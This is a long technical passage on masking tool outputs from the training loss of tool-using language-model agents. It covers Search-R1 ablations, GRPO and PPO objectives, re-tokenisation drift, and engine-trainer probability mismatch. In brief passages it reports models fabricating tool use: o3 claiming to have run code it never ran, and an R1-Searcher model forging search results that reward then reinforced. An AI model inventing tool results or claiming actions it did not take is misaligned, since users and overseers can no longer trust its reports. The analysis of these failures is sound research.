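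Verma's remedy is to add the markers and check the mask before training. The mask should be as long as the token sequence, contain at least one 1, and have zeros over every tool result. Printing one transcript with its mask and reading it also helps. The check for at least one 1 catches the Qwen3.5 fault but misses the opposite fault, a mask of all ones.

### How much of the loss comes from tool output

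Suppose a transcript has 40 action tokens with an average loss of 0.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and 160 tool-output tokens with an average loss of 2.0 nats. The total loss is 20 nats for the actions and 320 for the outputs. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic because tool outputs are often long and hard to predict.

- Without a mask, the average loss is 340 / 200 = 1.70.
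- With a mask, it is 20 / 40 = 0.50.
- Tool output accounts for 320 / 340, or 94%, of the unmasked loss.

If the model's loss on the action tokens halves, the masked average falls from 0.50 to 0.25, but the unmasked average falls only from 1.70 to 1.65. A developer tracking only the unmasked average could easily miss the improvement.

The 94% is a share of the loss, not of the learning. Some tool output, such as tomorrow's temperature, is unpredictable, so training can't bring its loss to zero. Once the model's probabilities match how often each value occurs, the gradients from different transcripts cancel out on average and add only noise. Before that point, they change the weights. With 160 output tokens for 40 action tokens, much of that change could go into predicting what tools return.

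A mask of zeros and ones treats all action tokens alike, but the weights can take other values. Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe AgentTune, a software library that has no connection with AgentTuning. Its SFT loss is

L = −Σ w_i log π(y_i | y_1, …, y_{i−1}, q),

where q is the user's request and w_i is 0 for tool outputs, 1 for reasoning and final answers, and 2 for tool calls. They double the weight on calls because a malformed call is a worse failure than imprecise prose.

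If 15 of the 40 action tokens in the example belong to the call, doubling their weight raises the call's share of the total from 38% to 55%. The extra weight applies to the choice of function and the arguments as well as the syntax. Constrained decoding can already guarantee the syntax, so systems that use it would benefit from doubling only if it improved the choice of function and arguments. Lyngkhoi and colleagues report their strongest result on searching legal contracts, where exactly correct answers rose from 60% to 69%. That gain came from reinforcement learning, so it isn't evidence for the SFT weights.

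AgentTune assigns one weight to each message, so the program that later turns messages into tokens must still handle message boundaries correctly. The library also records anything a person says during a task as an observation, with a weight of 0. The model can read a person's correction, but in training the correction looks the same as output from the environment.

### Does training on outputs teach a model to invent them?

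The usual argument for the mask is that it stops the model from learning to make up tool results. Without it, the loss falls when the model gives a high probability to a tool's result before seeing it. Over thousands of transcripts, the model gets better at writing plausible results, and in use it may write one instead of calling the tool. Verma calls this learning to "hallucinate the environment" and gives the example of a web agent that makes up page contents, field values and confirmation screens. The training loss would still fall smoothly, so the developer would have no warning.

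Verma offers no experiment to support this, and Lambert gives no evidence for the rule against predicting the external system. The comparison by Chen and colleagues comes closest to a test, and it found no consistent harm. But they counted correct answers and not invented search results, so their table wouldn't show whether a model had invented more of them.

The argument for the mask also has gaps. A working harness stops generation at the end of a call, so the model can't write the result there. To make up a result, it would have to skip the call or invent the result in its reasoning or answer. Yet the model also trains on the real calls in every unmasked transcript. The mask also can't remove the model's ability to write plausible tool output, because pretraining has already taught it to predict web pages and program output.

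Fine-tuning on unmasked outputs could still plausibly lead a model to invent tool results, because it gives the model a lot of practice at writing them in the exact format of its own tools. This could happen when a stop token fails or when a call seems unnecessary. Deployed models do invent tool use, as OpenAI's o3 did when it reported running code that it had never run, but such cases don't show that the training loss is the cause. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same transcripts, one with the mask and one without, and count how often each reports a result that no tool returned.

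## Search-R1: why reinforcement learning leaves out the retrieved text

In the supervised comparison by Chen and colleagues, masking the search results made no consistent difference. The mask matters more in reinforcement learning, because training multiplies each token's log-probability by an advantage that can be negative. Without a mask, training teaches the model to predict the search results in successful rollouts and to give lower probability to the results in failed ones, even if those results were accurate.

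*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to answer questions with a search engine and compared training with and without the mask.

### One rollout

The prompt describes four pairs of tags, for reasoning, search queries, retrieved information and the final answer. Under its instructions, the model must reason each time it gets new information and may search any number of times. The prompt contains no example of a good search.

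The harness lets the model write until it closes a search tag, closes an answer tag or ends its text. If the model closes a search tag, the harness retrieves three passages for the query from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and appends them between information tags. If the model closes an answer tag, the rollout ends. If it closes neither, the harness appends "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and lets the model continue. Each rollout allows at most four such actions.

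The sentence about rethinking is in the first person, but the model didn't write it. Search-R1 defines its mask only for tokens generated by the model and tokens returned by the search engine, and this sentence belongs to neither group. Its tokens should probably get a 0, since the model didn't choose them.

One test question was where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. A model trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston". The Search-R1 model searched for the perfume and identified the singer as Britney Spears. It then searched for her birthplace, looked up the town, and answered "McComb, Mississippi".

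The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. There is no separate reward for searching well or following the format. With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to search well enough to average 0.431 on seven question-answering datasets. Models from the same family averaged 0.304 when given retrieved passages along with the question, and 0.276 after reinforcement learning without search.

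### Which terms depend on the weights

Let x be the question and y_1 to y_n the tokens of a rollout. Call the positions that the policy wrote P and the positions that the search engine filled S. The probability of the whole rollout is a product of two kinds of factor, and its logarithm is a sum:

log Pr(y | x) = Σ_P log π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}) + Σ_S log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}).

Here π is the policy and q describes the search engine. If the engine always returns the same passages for the same query, q is 1 for the tokens of those passages and 0 for anything else.

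Training tries to raise the expected reward, which is the sum of Pr(y | x) R(y) over all possible rollouts. Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the model's weights. Since ∇Pr = Pr × ∇log Pr, the gradient of the expected reward is

E[ R(y) ∇log Pr(y | x) ] = E[ R(y) Σ_P ∇log π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}) ].

The search engine's terms disappear because q doesn't depend on the model's weights. Changing the model doesn't change how the engine responds to a given query. The mask is therefore exact in this setting, rather than an approximation that trades accuracy for stability.

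The model does influence which passages come back, because it writes the query. The formula accounts for this by including the query's tokens in P. If a query brings back a useful passage and the answer is right, training makes that query more likely.

### What scoring the passages adds

A program without the mask treats the retrieved tokens as if the policy had chosen them, so it adds an extra term,

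E[ A Σ_S ∇log π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}) ],

where A is the advantage, the reward minus some baseline. A single token is enough to show what this does.

Suppose that at some position the model gives "Mississippi" a probability of 0.2. Behind this probability is a raw score, the logit. If "Mississippi" is the token that appears, raising its logit increases the log-probability of the observed token at a rate of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If any other token appears, the rate is −0.2. When the model samples the token itself, the average is

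0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.2) = 0.

This zero is the reason a training program can subtract a baseline from the reward without changing the average gradient. But suppose the token comes from a passage that always says "Mississippi". Then the rate is 0.8 every time, and nothing cancels it. The extra term for this token, averaged over the rollouts that contain the passage, is

0.8 × (average reward of those rollouts − baseline).

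This term is zero only if rollouts with the passage do exactly as well as the baseline. Otherwise training pushes the model to predict the passage more or less strongly, depending on whether those rollouts did better or worse than the baseline. Collecting more rollouts doesn't remove this push, so the term is a bias rather than noise. Predicting the passage doesn't increase the reward, because the search engine returns it anyway.

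### A group of four

GRPO samples several rollouts for each question and compares them with one another. Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *RETOOLSQL*, who train a model to query databases, give the usual formula:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. If one rollout out of four succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is √0.1875, or about 0.433. The successful rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. (With the sample standard deviation, the values would be 1.5 and −0.5.)

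Four invented rollouts on the perfume question could look like this:

| Rollout | Passages retrieved | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The perfume, Spears's biography | McComb, Mississippi | 1 | 1.73 |
| 2 | The perfume, Spears's biography, the town of McComb | McComb | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | The perfume | Los Angeles, California | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | The perfume | Britney Spears | 0 | −0.58 |

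Every passage is accurate. The mask excludes them all from the objective. Without it, ignoring differences in length and preceding text, each passage's weight would be the sum of the advantages of the rollouts it appears in. The perfume passage appears in all four, so its weight would be zero. The biography's would be 1.73 − 0.58 = 1.15. The article on McComb appears only in the second rollout, so its weight would be −0.58.

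That article describes McComb as a city in Pike County, Mississippi. The second rollout failed because its answer left out the state, so an unmasked update would make the model less likely to predict "Mississippi" after "Pike County". The update can change only the weights, not the article or the search engine, and the model also uses those weights to read and to remember facts.

Scoring is still unfair with the mask, since the three sensible searches in the second rollout also get −0.58 and become less likely. But the model chose those searches, so the cancellation described above applies to them. Over many rollouts, searches that tend to help will appear more often in the successful ones.

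### The mask inside PPO and GRPO

Jin and colleagues use two training algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO. In both, the main part of the objective for one rollout is

(1 / Σ I_t) Σ I_t min( ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t ),

where I_t is the same loss mask as m_t in SFT, with zeros for the retrieved tokens. The two algorithms differ mainly in the advantage. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same one. PPO trains a second model, the critic, to predict the reward from each point in the rollout, and with the settings used for Search-R1 the advantage at a token is essentially the final reward minus that prediction.

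The ratio ρ_t is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the slightly older weights that produced the rollout. It corrects for the small mismatch between the two sets of weights. The clip, with ε = 0.2, removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than about 20% in the rewarded direction based on one batch. For a retrieved token, the correct ratio is always 1, since the search engine behaves the same under both sets of weights. Without the mask, the program would instead use the ratio of two predicted probabilities for what the engine would return.

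As in SFT, the mask also changes the number of tokens the loss is averaged over. If a rollout has 150 tokens from the model and 1,000 from Wikipedia, an unmasked average gives the model's tokens only 13% of the weight, so the retrieved tokens would dilute the training signal even if they did no other harm.

Both algorithms also include a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before training. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For whole rollouts it is the average of

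log Pr(y | x) − log Pr_ref(y | x) = Σ_P [ log π(y_t | …) − log π_ref(y_t | …) ].

The search engine's factor is the same in both probabilities, so it cancels. Search-R1 therefore also applies the mask to the penalty in GRPO. Without the mask, part of the penalty would measure how differently the two models predict the retrieved Wikipedia text, which is irrelevant to what either model would do.

### What happened without the mask

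To test the mask, Jin and colleagues trained two base models (models that have only been pretrained) with PPO, once with it and once without. The scores are the share of answers that exactly match the reference:

| Dataset | 7B, masked | 7B, unmasked | 3B, masked | 3B, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.480 | 0.388 | 0.406 | 0.346 |
| TriviaQA | 0.638 | 0.567 | 0.587 | 0.484 |
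| PopQA | 0.457 | 0.391 | 0.435 | 0.365 |
| HotpotQA | 0.433 | 0.325 | 0.284 | 0.241 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.382 | 0.321 | 0.273 | 0.244 |
| Musique | 0.196 | 0.108 | 0.049 | 0.053 |
| Bamboogle | 0.432 | 0.304 | 0.088 | 0.104 |
| Average | 0.431 | 0.343 | 0.303 | 0.262 |

On every dataset, the larger model did better with the mask, by 0.088 on average. The smaller model gained about half as much, and did slightly better without the mask on Musique and Bamboogle. Those two differences are tiny, but they contradict the description of the masked model as "consistently" better.

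This is good evidence that leaving out the mask can hurt, but weaker evidence about how much. The seven scores in a column all come from one trained model, so they aren't seven independent tests, and Jin and colleagues report no repeated runs. Other choices moved the 7B base model's average by similar amounts. Replacing PPO with GRPO, with the mask on, gave 0.350, hardly better than PPO without the mask, though GRPO did slightly better than PPO for the instruction-tuned 7B model (0.396 against 0.385). Within GRPO, sampling one rollout per question instead of five raised the base model's average from 0.350 to 0.410. With PPO, retrieving one passage per search instead of three lowered it from 0.431 to 0.375. Given this much variation, a repeat of the ablation could easily give a gap quite different from 0.088.

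Jin and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and, when a run diverged, went back to the most recent stable one. They describe masked training as more stable, but don't report whether either unmasked run diverged. If one did, its lower score could come partly from fewer steps of useful training, rather than from learning a worse policy over the full 500 steps.

The bias didn't prevent learning. Without the mask, the 7B model still beat both ordinary retrieval (0.304) and reinforcement learning without search (0.276), while the 3B model scored 0.262, just below the 0.270 for ordinary retrieval at that size.

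The ablation also doesn't show which of the mask's effects matters most, because removing the mask both adds the biased term and dilutes the model's own tokens. A run that masked the passages but kept the larger divisor would help separate the two effects. The result also doesn't show that learning to predict search results is harmful. The unmasked objective raises or lowers the probability of those results depending on the reward, whereas a separate prediction loss on tool outputs, as in ECHO and ActObs, always raises it.

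### Masking without an ablation, and forged documents

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reached the same design in the same month with *R1-Searcher*. They mask the retrieved documents because the model isn't supposed to generate them, and they report no comparison without the mask. By August 2026 the mask was standard practice. Kakkar and colleagues leave database output out of both the ratio and the loss because it consists of "tokens the model never chose", and they don't test the alternative either. They add that unmasked training would reward the model for memorising database rows, which is true only of rollouts with a positive advantage. When the advantage is negative, training would make the rows less likely.

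R1-Searcher also provides some evidence that masking alone does not stop a model from inventing tool outputs. Its model sometimes wrote the document tags without first writing a query, and filled them with invented text. The reward's format rules had to forbid this. In the main stage of training, a rollout that broke those rules lost 2 points, while a perfect answer earned only 1.

The training method included the mask, so a model can evidently learn to forge search results even though training never scores it on predicting real ones. Reward alone can encourage this, because when a forged document leads to a correct answer, training makes everything the model wrote in that rollout more likely, including the forged document.

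Masking by tags is also vulnerable to forged documents. Song and colleagues mask the text inside document tags. If their program masked forged documents too, the forged words were left out of the loss, and the penalty could act only on the rest of the rollout. Labelling each span's source while building the transcript, as Verma recommends, would avoid this problem.

### When the model writes its own search results

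In SSRL (self-search reinforcement learning), the model writes the search results on purpose. *SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same prompt as Search-R1, but no search engine during training. The model writes a query, then writes what it remembers on the subject between the information tags, and continues to an answer in one uninterrupted generation. The aim is to avoid paying for searches.

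The argument for the mask no longer applies here because the policy sampled every token. S is therefore empty, and the information text belongs in the gradient like everything else. Masking it removes terms that depend on the weights, so if either version is biased now, it is the masked one.

Yet when Fan and colleagues used GRPO to train two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, the versions trained with a mask over the information text did better across their benchmarks than those trained without one. The masked 8B model also wrote more searches as training went on. So bias from foreign tokens can't be the only reason masks help, and it may not explain all of the gap in the Search-R1 ablation.

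Fan and colleagues suggest that the mask makes the model reason more by preventing it from simply copying retrieved information. But the model can still read and copy text that the loss mask covers. They did observe more searching, but that could as easily be a result of better training as its cause.

Noise seems a more likely explanation. Suppose that in the second perfume rollout the model had recalled the facts about McComb from memory instead of retrieving them. The rollout would still fail, and GRPO would still make the correct recollection less likely. Such errors cancel on average over many rollouts, because the model generated those tokens itself. But SSRL used only five rollouts per question, and the recalled passages add many tokens that all get the same reward. Masking them removes that noise along with some useful signal. It may also keep correct knowledge from being weakened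 by failures that had other causes. Fan and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

Another of their experiments gave mostly the opposite result. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model trains on the benchmark questions themselves without seeing the correct answers. It samples many answers to each question, and the most common one serves as the reference for the reward. The average scores, in per cent, were:

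| Model | TTRL, masked | TTRL, unmasked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.9 | 56.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.5 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.3 | 48.4 |

Three of the four models did better without the mask. Fan and colleagues call the unmasked results slightly better, but Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.1 points higher without the mask, which is about as large as the mask's advantage in the 7B Search-R1 ablation.

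The noise explanation partly fits this result. TTRL used 32 rollouts per question, so the training signal for any one passage depended less on chance, and there was less to gain from dropping terms. But the TTRL runs also differed in their learning rate, batch size and source of reward, and used no KL penalty. The 8B Llama model doesn't fit the pattern at all.

A correct mask doesn't guarantee stable training either. In a further experiment, Fan and colleagues had a frozen copy of the starting model write the information text while the policy wrote the rest. They masked the information text, as the derivation requires for text from outside the policy, but training still collapsed after about 100 steps. The 3B Llama model averaged 21.9, compared with 35.2 when it wrote the information itself, and the 8B model averaged 22.4, compared with 43.1. In the ordinary SSRL runs, the masked passages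 could still change during training because the model wrote them with the same weights it used for its reasoning and answers.

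## Training on tokens the model never produced: the re-tokenisation fault

The derivation of the Search-R1 mask assumes that the policy sampled every token marked 1, and that training scores each one after the same tokens that preceded it in the rollout. A common way of writing the training loop breaks this assumption, often without raising an error. Gallouédec and Rasul describe the fault in *Token-In, Token-Out Done Right*, the Hugging Face article that tested 19 chat templates.

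The harness stores the conversation as a list of messages. On each turn, it encodes the list into tokens, the model generates more tokens, and the harness decodes those into text to look for a tool call. It saves the call as a structured message, adds the tool's result, and encodes the whole conversation again for the next turn. At the end, the training program encodes the finished list once more and computes the loss on the resulting tokens. Their IDs may differ from the ones the model produced, even if the text is identical.

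### One word, two splits

A tokeniser always splits a given string in the same way, but the model samples one token at a time and can produce the same string from different tokens. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives the example of the word "HAVING", which a model might generate as "H" and "AVING" but the tokeniser might later split into "HAV" and "ING".

If this happens in a successful rollout, the update makes "HAV" more likely, and "ING" more likely after it, when it should reinforce "H" and then "AVING", the tokens the policy sampled. The ratio in PPO and GRPO is also wrong. Suppose the model gave "H" a probability of 0.02 when it sampled that token, and gives "HAV" 0.30 in the same position. A program that stored the 0.02 computes a ratio of 0.30 / 0.02 = 15, although the weights haven't changed and the correct ratio is 1. The ratio is meant to correct for a change in one token's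 probability, so it can't correct for comparing two different tokens.

Both splits of "HAVING" have two tokens, so later tokens keep their positions. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), which describes a training framework called Miles, gives an example where they shift. The model writes "Hel" and "lo", but the tokeniser turns "Hello" into one token, so everything after it moves one position earlier. If the program still uses a mask built from the original lengths, the last 1 meant for the tool call falls on the first token of the tool message. Gallouédec and Rasul mention that such a run may eventually stop with a shape mismatch error, which at least alerts the developer.

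The program could rebuild the mask by searching the re-encoded conversation for role markers. The mask would then match the re-encoded tokens, but the loss would still include tokens that the model never sampled.

Parsing the call into a structured message can change the text as well. In an example from LMSYS, the model writes compact JSON, and the template adds a space after every comma and colon when it rewrites the call. Prime Intellect's *renderers* (2026) describes a parser that read `false` as a Python value and a template that wrote it back as `False`. According to vLLM, some parsers also repair broken JSON. The training sequence then contains a valid call where the model wrote an invalid one, so training can't correct the mistake.

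Re-tokenisation also affects the tokens it leaves unchanged, because the model's probability for each token depends on everything before it. A changed space in the first tool call slightly alters the context for every later token in the rollout.

Gallouédec and Rasul report occasional spikes in the loss as a symptom, but they don't compare runs with and without the fault. The mathematical objection is sound, but it is less clear how much performance a typical training run loses.

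### Keeping the sampled tokens

One remedy, called token-in, token-out training, is never to re-encode text decoded from the model's tokens. The harness keeps one growing buffer of token IDs and appends the model's tokens exactly as sampled. It decodes a copy to find the tool call and runs the tool, but doesn't put the decoded text back in the prompt.

The harness builds the mask at the same time, so no program has to work out afterwards which tokens the model wrote. In the article's calculator example for Qwen2.5, the model's call to compute 2 + 2 takes 21 tokens, so the mask gets 21 ones. The tool message takes 18 tokens, including the header that starts the model's next turn, so the mask gets 18 zeros. If the model then answers "4." and ends its turn, the mask gets three more ones.

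The harness still needs the chat template to wrap the tool's result in the right markers. It gets those tokens by subtraction:

1. It renders a dummy conversation that ends with a tool call.
2. It renders the same conversation with the tool message added.
3. It removes the first sequence from the start of the second and appends the remainder to the buffer.

The dummy can be very short, since the model's real tokens are already in the buffer.

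A developer who follows the printed recipe literally will lose a newline. Qwen's template puts a newline after each end token, but the model stops at the end token. The subtraction removes the newline, so it never reaches the buffer. Training remains consistent because the model also samples without the newline, but the deployed model will receive a slightly different format. LMSYS adds the missing newline for Qwen3. For GLM-4.7, Miles has to replace a token. That model ends its turn by producing the marker that opens the next message, and it may produce the marker for the wrong role. Miles overwrites the wrong marker and sets its mask entry to 0.

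### Prefix preservation

The subtraction works only if adding a tool message leaves all the earlier tokens unchanged:

render(conversation + tool message) must begin with render(conversation).

Gallouédec and Rasul call this prefix preservation. It applies only to tool messages, so a template may still rewrite old reasoning when a user message arrives. Of the 19 model families they tested, only Qwen3 failed.

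Its template writes a reasoning block only if the message contains reasoning or is the last in the conversation, so the empty block before a tool call disappears once a result follows. The text before the tool message is then shorter than expected in the second rendering, so the subtraction cuts off the start of the tool message. Changing one line of the template to make the condition always true fixes this, because the empty block then appears in both renderings and cancels out.

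The test uses one dummy conversation with one tool message, so passing it does not guarantee that every harness will work. For example, Terminus-2, a harness for terminal tasks, puts terminal output in user messages. The default templates of Qwen3 and Kimi K2 drop all reasoning before the last user message, so each new terminal output removes reasoning the model had just used. Miles provides altered templates that keep the reasoning, and developers are asked to declare which roles their harness will add.

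### Renderers

Prime Intellect tried the general method first, then abandoned it. The method used a dummy conversation with an assistant message but no user message, which made templates like Qwen3.5's raise an error. Other templates accepted the conversation but produced the wrong tokens. When the method failed, the program went back to re-encoding the messages, which brought back the original fault.

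A renderer replaces the template with Python code written for one model family. It turns messages into tokens, parses the model's tokens, and records which message each token came from. That record gives the mask directly. The renderer also appends new tool messages to the buffer, or returns nothing if it can't do so safely. The drawback is that someone has to write and maintain a renderer for each family.

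Gallouédec and Rasul think most training loops don't need a renderer. Their dummy conversation includes a user message, which avoids the error Prime Intellect encountered, and Qwen3.5 passes their test. They accept that a renderer may be the only option when the model's server accepts messages but not tokens.

Gallouédec and Rasul disagree with Prime Intellect about truncation, which happens when the model reaches a length limit before writing its end token. A renderer adds the missing end token with a mask entry of 0. Gallouédec and Rasul say no repair is needed because the rollout is over. They are right when the limit applies to the whole rollout. But some harnesses also limit each turn, and a harness that continues after a truncated turn has to close that turn somehow.

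Many agent frameworks can't handle tokens because they use APIs that return only text. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return the prompt and response token IDs along with the text, so these frameworks can keep working with messages while the training program records the IDs.

An unbroken prefix also saves a lot of computation. If each prompt extends the previous one exactly, the whole rollout is a single training sequence. If every turn breaks the prefix, each turn needs its own sequence with all the earlier turns as context. For five turns of equal length, that means processing 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 turn-lengths instead of 5. LMSYS puts a typical software-repair task at 30 to 50 turns, which would mean between 15 and 26 times the work.

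### When the harness rewrites the history

Some harnesses change the history on purpose. Codex replaces a long history with a shorter one, many templates delete old reasoning, and a main agent may receive only a summary of a sub-agent's work. After such a change, no single sequence gives every sampled token its true context, because the model produced the earlier tokens from the original history and the later ones from the changed history.

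Gallouédec and Rasul recommend finding the last rewrite and treating everything up to and including it as a prompt, with a mask of zeros, so that only the tokens after it count in the loss. If the model wrote 40,000 tokens and the last rewrite was a summary that came after 38,000 of them, training uses only the final 2,000. If the model wrote that summary itself, the mask excludes it too, so the model gets no direct training in summarising.

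After a rewrite, the training objective is undefined only for the single combined sequence, so their claim that it is undefined is too strong. Each token still has a definite probability in the context where the model sampled it, and the derivation of the mask requires only that. A program can therefore split the rollout at each rewrite and train on every piece with its own context, as Prime Intellect does when a prefix breaks. This keeps the early tokens in training, but the program has to process some text more than once.

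Smaller rewrites are easier to miss. Prime Intellect found that the coding agent opencode could change a call to a tool named "Bash" into a call to "bash" before saving it. A renderer can't undo this because the change happens before rendering. Prime Intellect recommends leaving the sampled history unchanged and recording any deliberate rewrite as a separate event.

### Same tokens, different probabilities

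The same token in the same context can still get a different probability during training than it got during generation. Developers usually generate rollouts with a fast inference engine such as vLLM and compute the gradients with a separate program. The two programs add numbers in different orders and at different precision, and rounding after each step makes their results differ slightly. In an early account of the problem, Yao, Liu and colleagues (a different Yao from ReAct's) found tokens that the engine gave a probability of 1 and the trainer gave a probability of 0, with the same weights.

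The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can send a token to different experts, and the probabilities then change sharply.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* why the clip in PPO and GRPO doesn't prevent the damage. They describe a token with a probability of 0.9 in the engine and 0.001 in the trainer, and give the ratio as about 900. These probabilities should be swapped, because the ratio is the trainer's probability divided by the engine's. The model rarely samples a token with a probability of 0.001 in the engine, but a long rollout offers many chances. If the rollout failed with an advantage of −0.58, the unclipped value is 900 × −0.58 = −522 and the clipped value is 1.2 × −0.58 = −0.70. The objective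 takes the smaller value, −522, so a rounding error on one token can outweigh hundreds of ordinary tokens.

Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, met this kind of instability when training agents to work in a terminal, and their runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. Computing the model's last layer, which produces the token scores, in 32-bit precision greatly reduced the largest gaps between engine and trainer for Qwen 3.5. Qwen 3 had no large gaps before the change. They also used DPPO, a variant of GRPO from Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. DPPO limits the absolute change in a token's probability, whereas the ordinary clip limits the ratio. With the threshold of 0.1 that Ivison and colleagues chose, a token whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002 still counts, although its ratio is 2. A fall from 0.90 to 0.75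 in a failed rollout exceeds the threshold, although its ratio of 0.83 would pass the ordinary clip.

They had other problems besides numerical mismatch. Larger groups of rollouts helped in early experiments, and they report that with more reliable sandboxes (the isolated machines where the agent's commands run), a run that would have collapsed at 300 steps could continue smoothly to 1,000.

Li and colleagues propose a stricter mask that excludes an entire rollout from training if the KL divergence between the engine and the trainer is too large at any token. Their argument starts from a standard limit on how far the real change in reward from an update can differ from the predicted change. For T tokens and a largest divergence of δ, the limit is T(T − 1)δ. With 4,096 tokens and δ = 0.0001, this is about 1,677, which is useless when the highest possible reward is 1. On the same assumptions,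 their own limit is 8.2, or 4.1 with an additional measure of divergence. Both are much smaller, but still too large to guarantee anything about a reward between 0 and 1.

Li and colleagues tested their mask on mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and it kept training stable where ordinary clipping did not. They claim in their ICML 2026 summary that the method "completely eliminates training collapse", but their results are more modest, since two looser versions of the mask worked only when used together.

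They didn't test tool use, where rollouts are much longer. Suppose one token in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, independently of the others. About 66% of rollouts with 4,096 model-written tokens would pass, but only about one in 22,000 rollouts with 100,000 such tokens would. Li and colleagues recognise this bias against long rollouts and offer versions that adjust for length.

Other developers try to remove the disagreement itself. *T1* (2026), on training terminal agents, describes a method that records which experts the engine used and makes the trainer use the same ones. In *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, the vLLM and TorchTitan teams present a training run on a small Qwen3 model in which the two programs' numbers match to the last bit.

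### When control tokens take over

Training can also destroy the call format. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026), Hao, Jin and colleagues trained two small Qwen models with GRPO on 300 questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Each question required several tool calls, and the reward was 1 only if the model completed the whole task.

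At first, Qwen2.5-1.5B kept tool calls and ordinary replies separate. Then fragments of the call format began to appear in its replies. Eventually, nearly all its output was the marker that opens a tool call followed immediately by the token that ends the turn. The loss mask does not prevent this, because the model generates these tokens itself and they are correctly included in the loss.

Hao and colleagues also tested the trained models on ACEBench, a benchmark with unfamiliar tools, once in Qwen's usual call format and once in ACEBench's own. The average scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B, in per cent, were:

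| Training | Berkeley benchmark | ACEBench, Qwen's format | ACEBench, its own format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| GRPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 17.3 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| GRPO alternating with SFT on failed questions | 20.0 | 21.6 | 8.8 |
| The same, plus written reviews of the rollouts | 25.8 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

The GRPO model scored zero in Qwen's format but almost matched the untrained model in ACEBench's. It could still choose tools and arguments, so the collapse was mostly in its formatting. Hao and colleagues attribute it to sharp rises in the probability of a few control tokens. They show that these tokens came to dominate, but not why the reward reinforced them.

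Alternating GRPO with SFT prevented the collapse, since SFT keeps giving the model correct calls to imitate. But it also tied the model to one format, and every version with SFT did worse on ACEBench than the untrained model. SFT followed by GRPO also failed on the second model, Qwen3-1.7B, whose score on the Berkeley benchmark fell from 12.5% to zero.

The fault that Gallouédec and Rasul describe may explain part of the trouble with Qwen3. To turn off the model's reasoning, Hao and colleagues put an empty reasoning block before each action during the rollout, and they say they removed it for the gradient update. If they deleted the block from the sequence, rather than only masking it, training scored every action in a different context from the one in which the model produced it. In another experiment, they removed context on purpose, giving the model hints in some rollouts and deleting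 them before the update, and both models ended below 1%. But GRPO without hints also reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B to zero, so the missing context can't be the whole explanation.

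## ECHO and ActObs: training on tool outputs after all

On hard tasks, all the rollouts in a GRPO group often fail. Each one then gets an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) trained agents to work in a computer terminal, where often fewer than 15% of an 8-billion-parameter model's rollouts succeeded. The failed rollouts still contained file listings, error messages and test results, which were responses to commands the model had chosen. The model could read these responses, but the usual mask would have kept them out of the loss.

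In 2026, three groups of researchers included tool outputs in the training loss again. ECHO, published by Microsoft Research in May, adds a loss on terminal output during reinforcement learning. PaW, published in June, does the same with a loss designed for noisy output. ActObs, published in September by researchers at the University of Maryland and AWS, removes the mask only during supervised fine-tuning.

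All three rest on an argument about world models, meaning a model's ability to predict how an action will change its environment. Terminal output shows only part of a machine's state, so to predict that a test will fail, the model has to track which files its earlier commands changed. It uses the same weights to choose its next command, so learning to predict outputs might also improve its choices. But a model can predict what a command would print and still fail to choose the command the task requires, and a lot of output is irrelevant to that choice. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the training helps.

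### ECHO's second loss

ECHO leaves the GRPO loss masked as usual and adds a second loss with a different mask:

L = L_GRPO + λ L_env

L_env = −(1/|O|) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), summing over t in O′.

Here O is the set of all positions in the messages returned to the model, and O′ is the subset that holds terminal output. The rest of O consists of the harness's warnings about badly formatted commands. Shrivastava and colleagues excluded these warnings because the model memorised them within about 60 training steps, with the average loss per warning token falling from 5.6 nats to under 0.05. The training program already computes probabilities at every position, so the extra loss requires no new rollouts and no second pass through the model.

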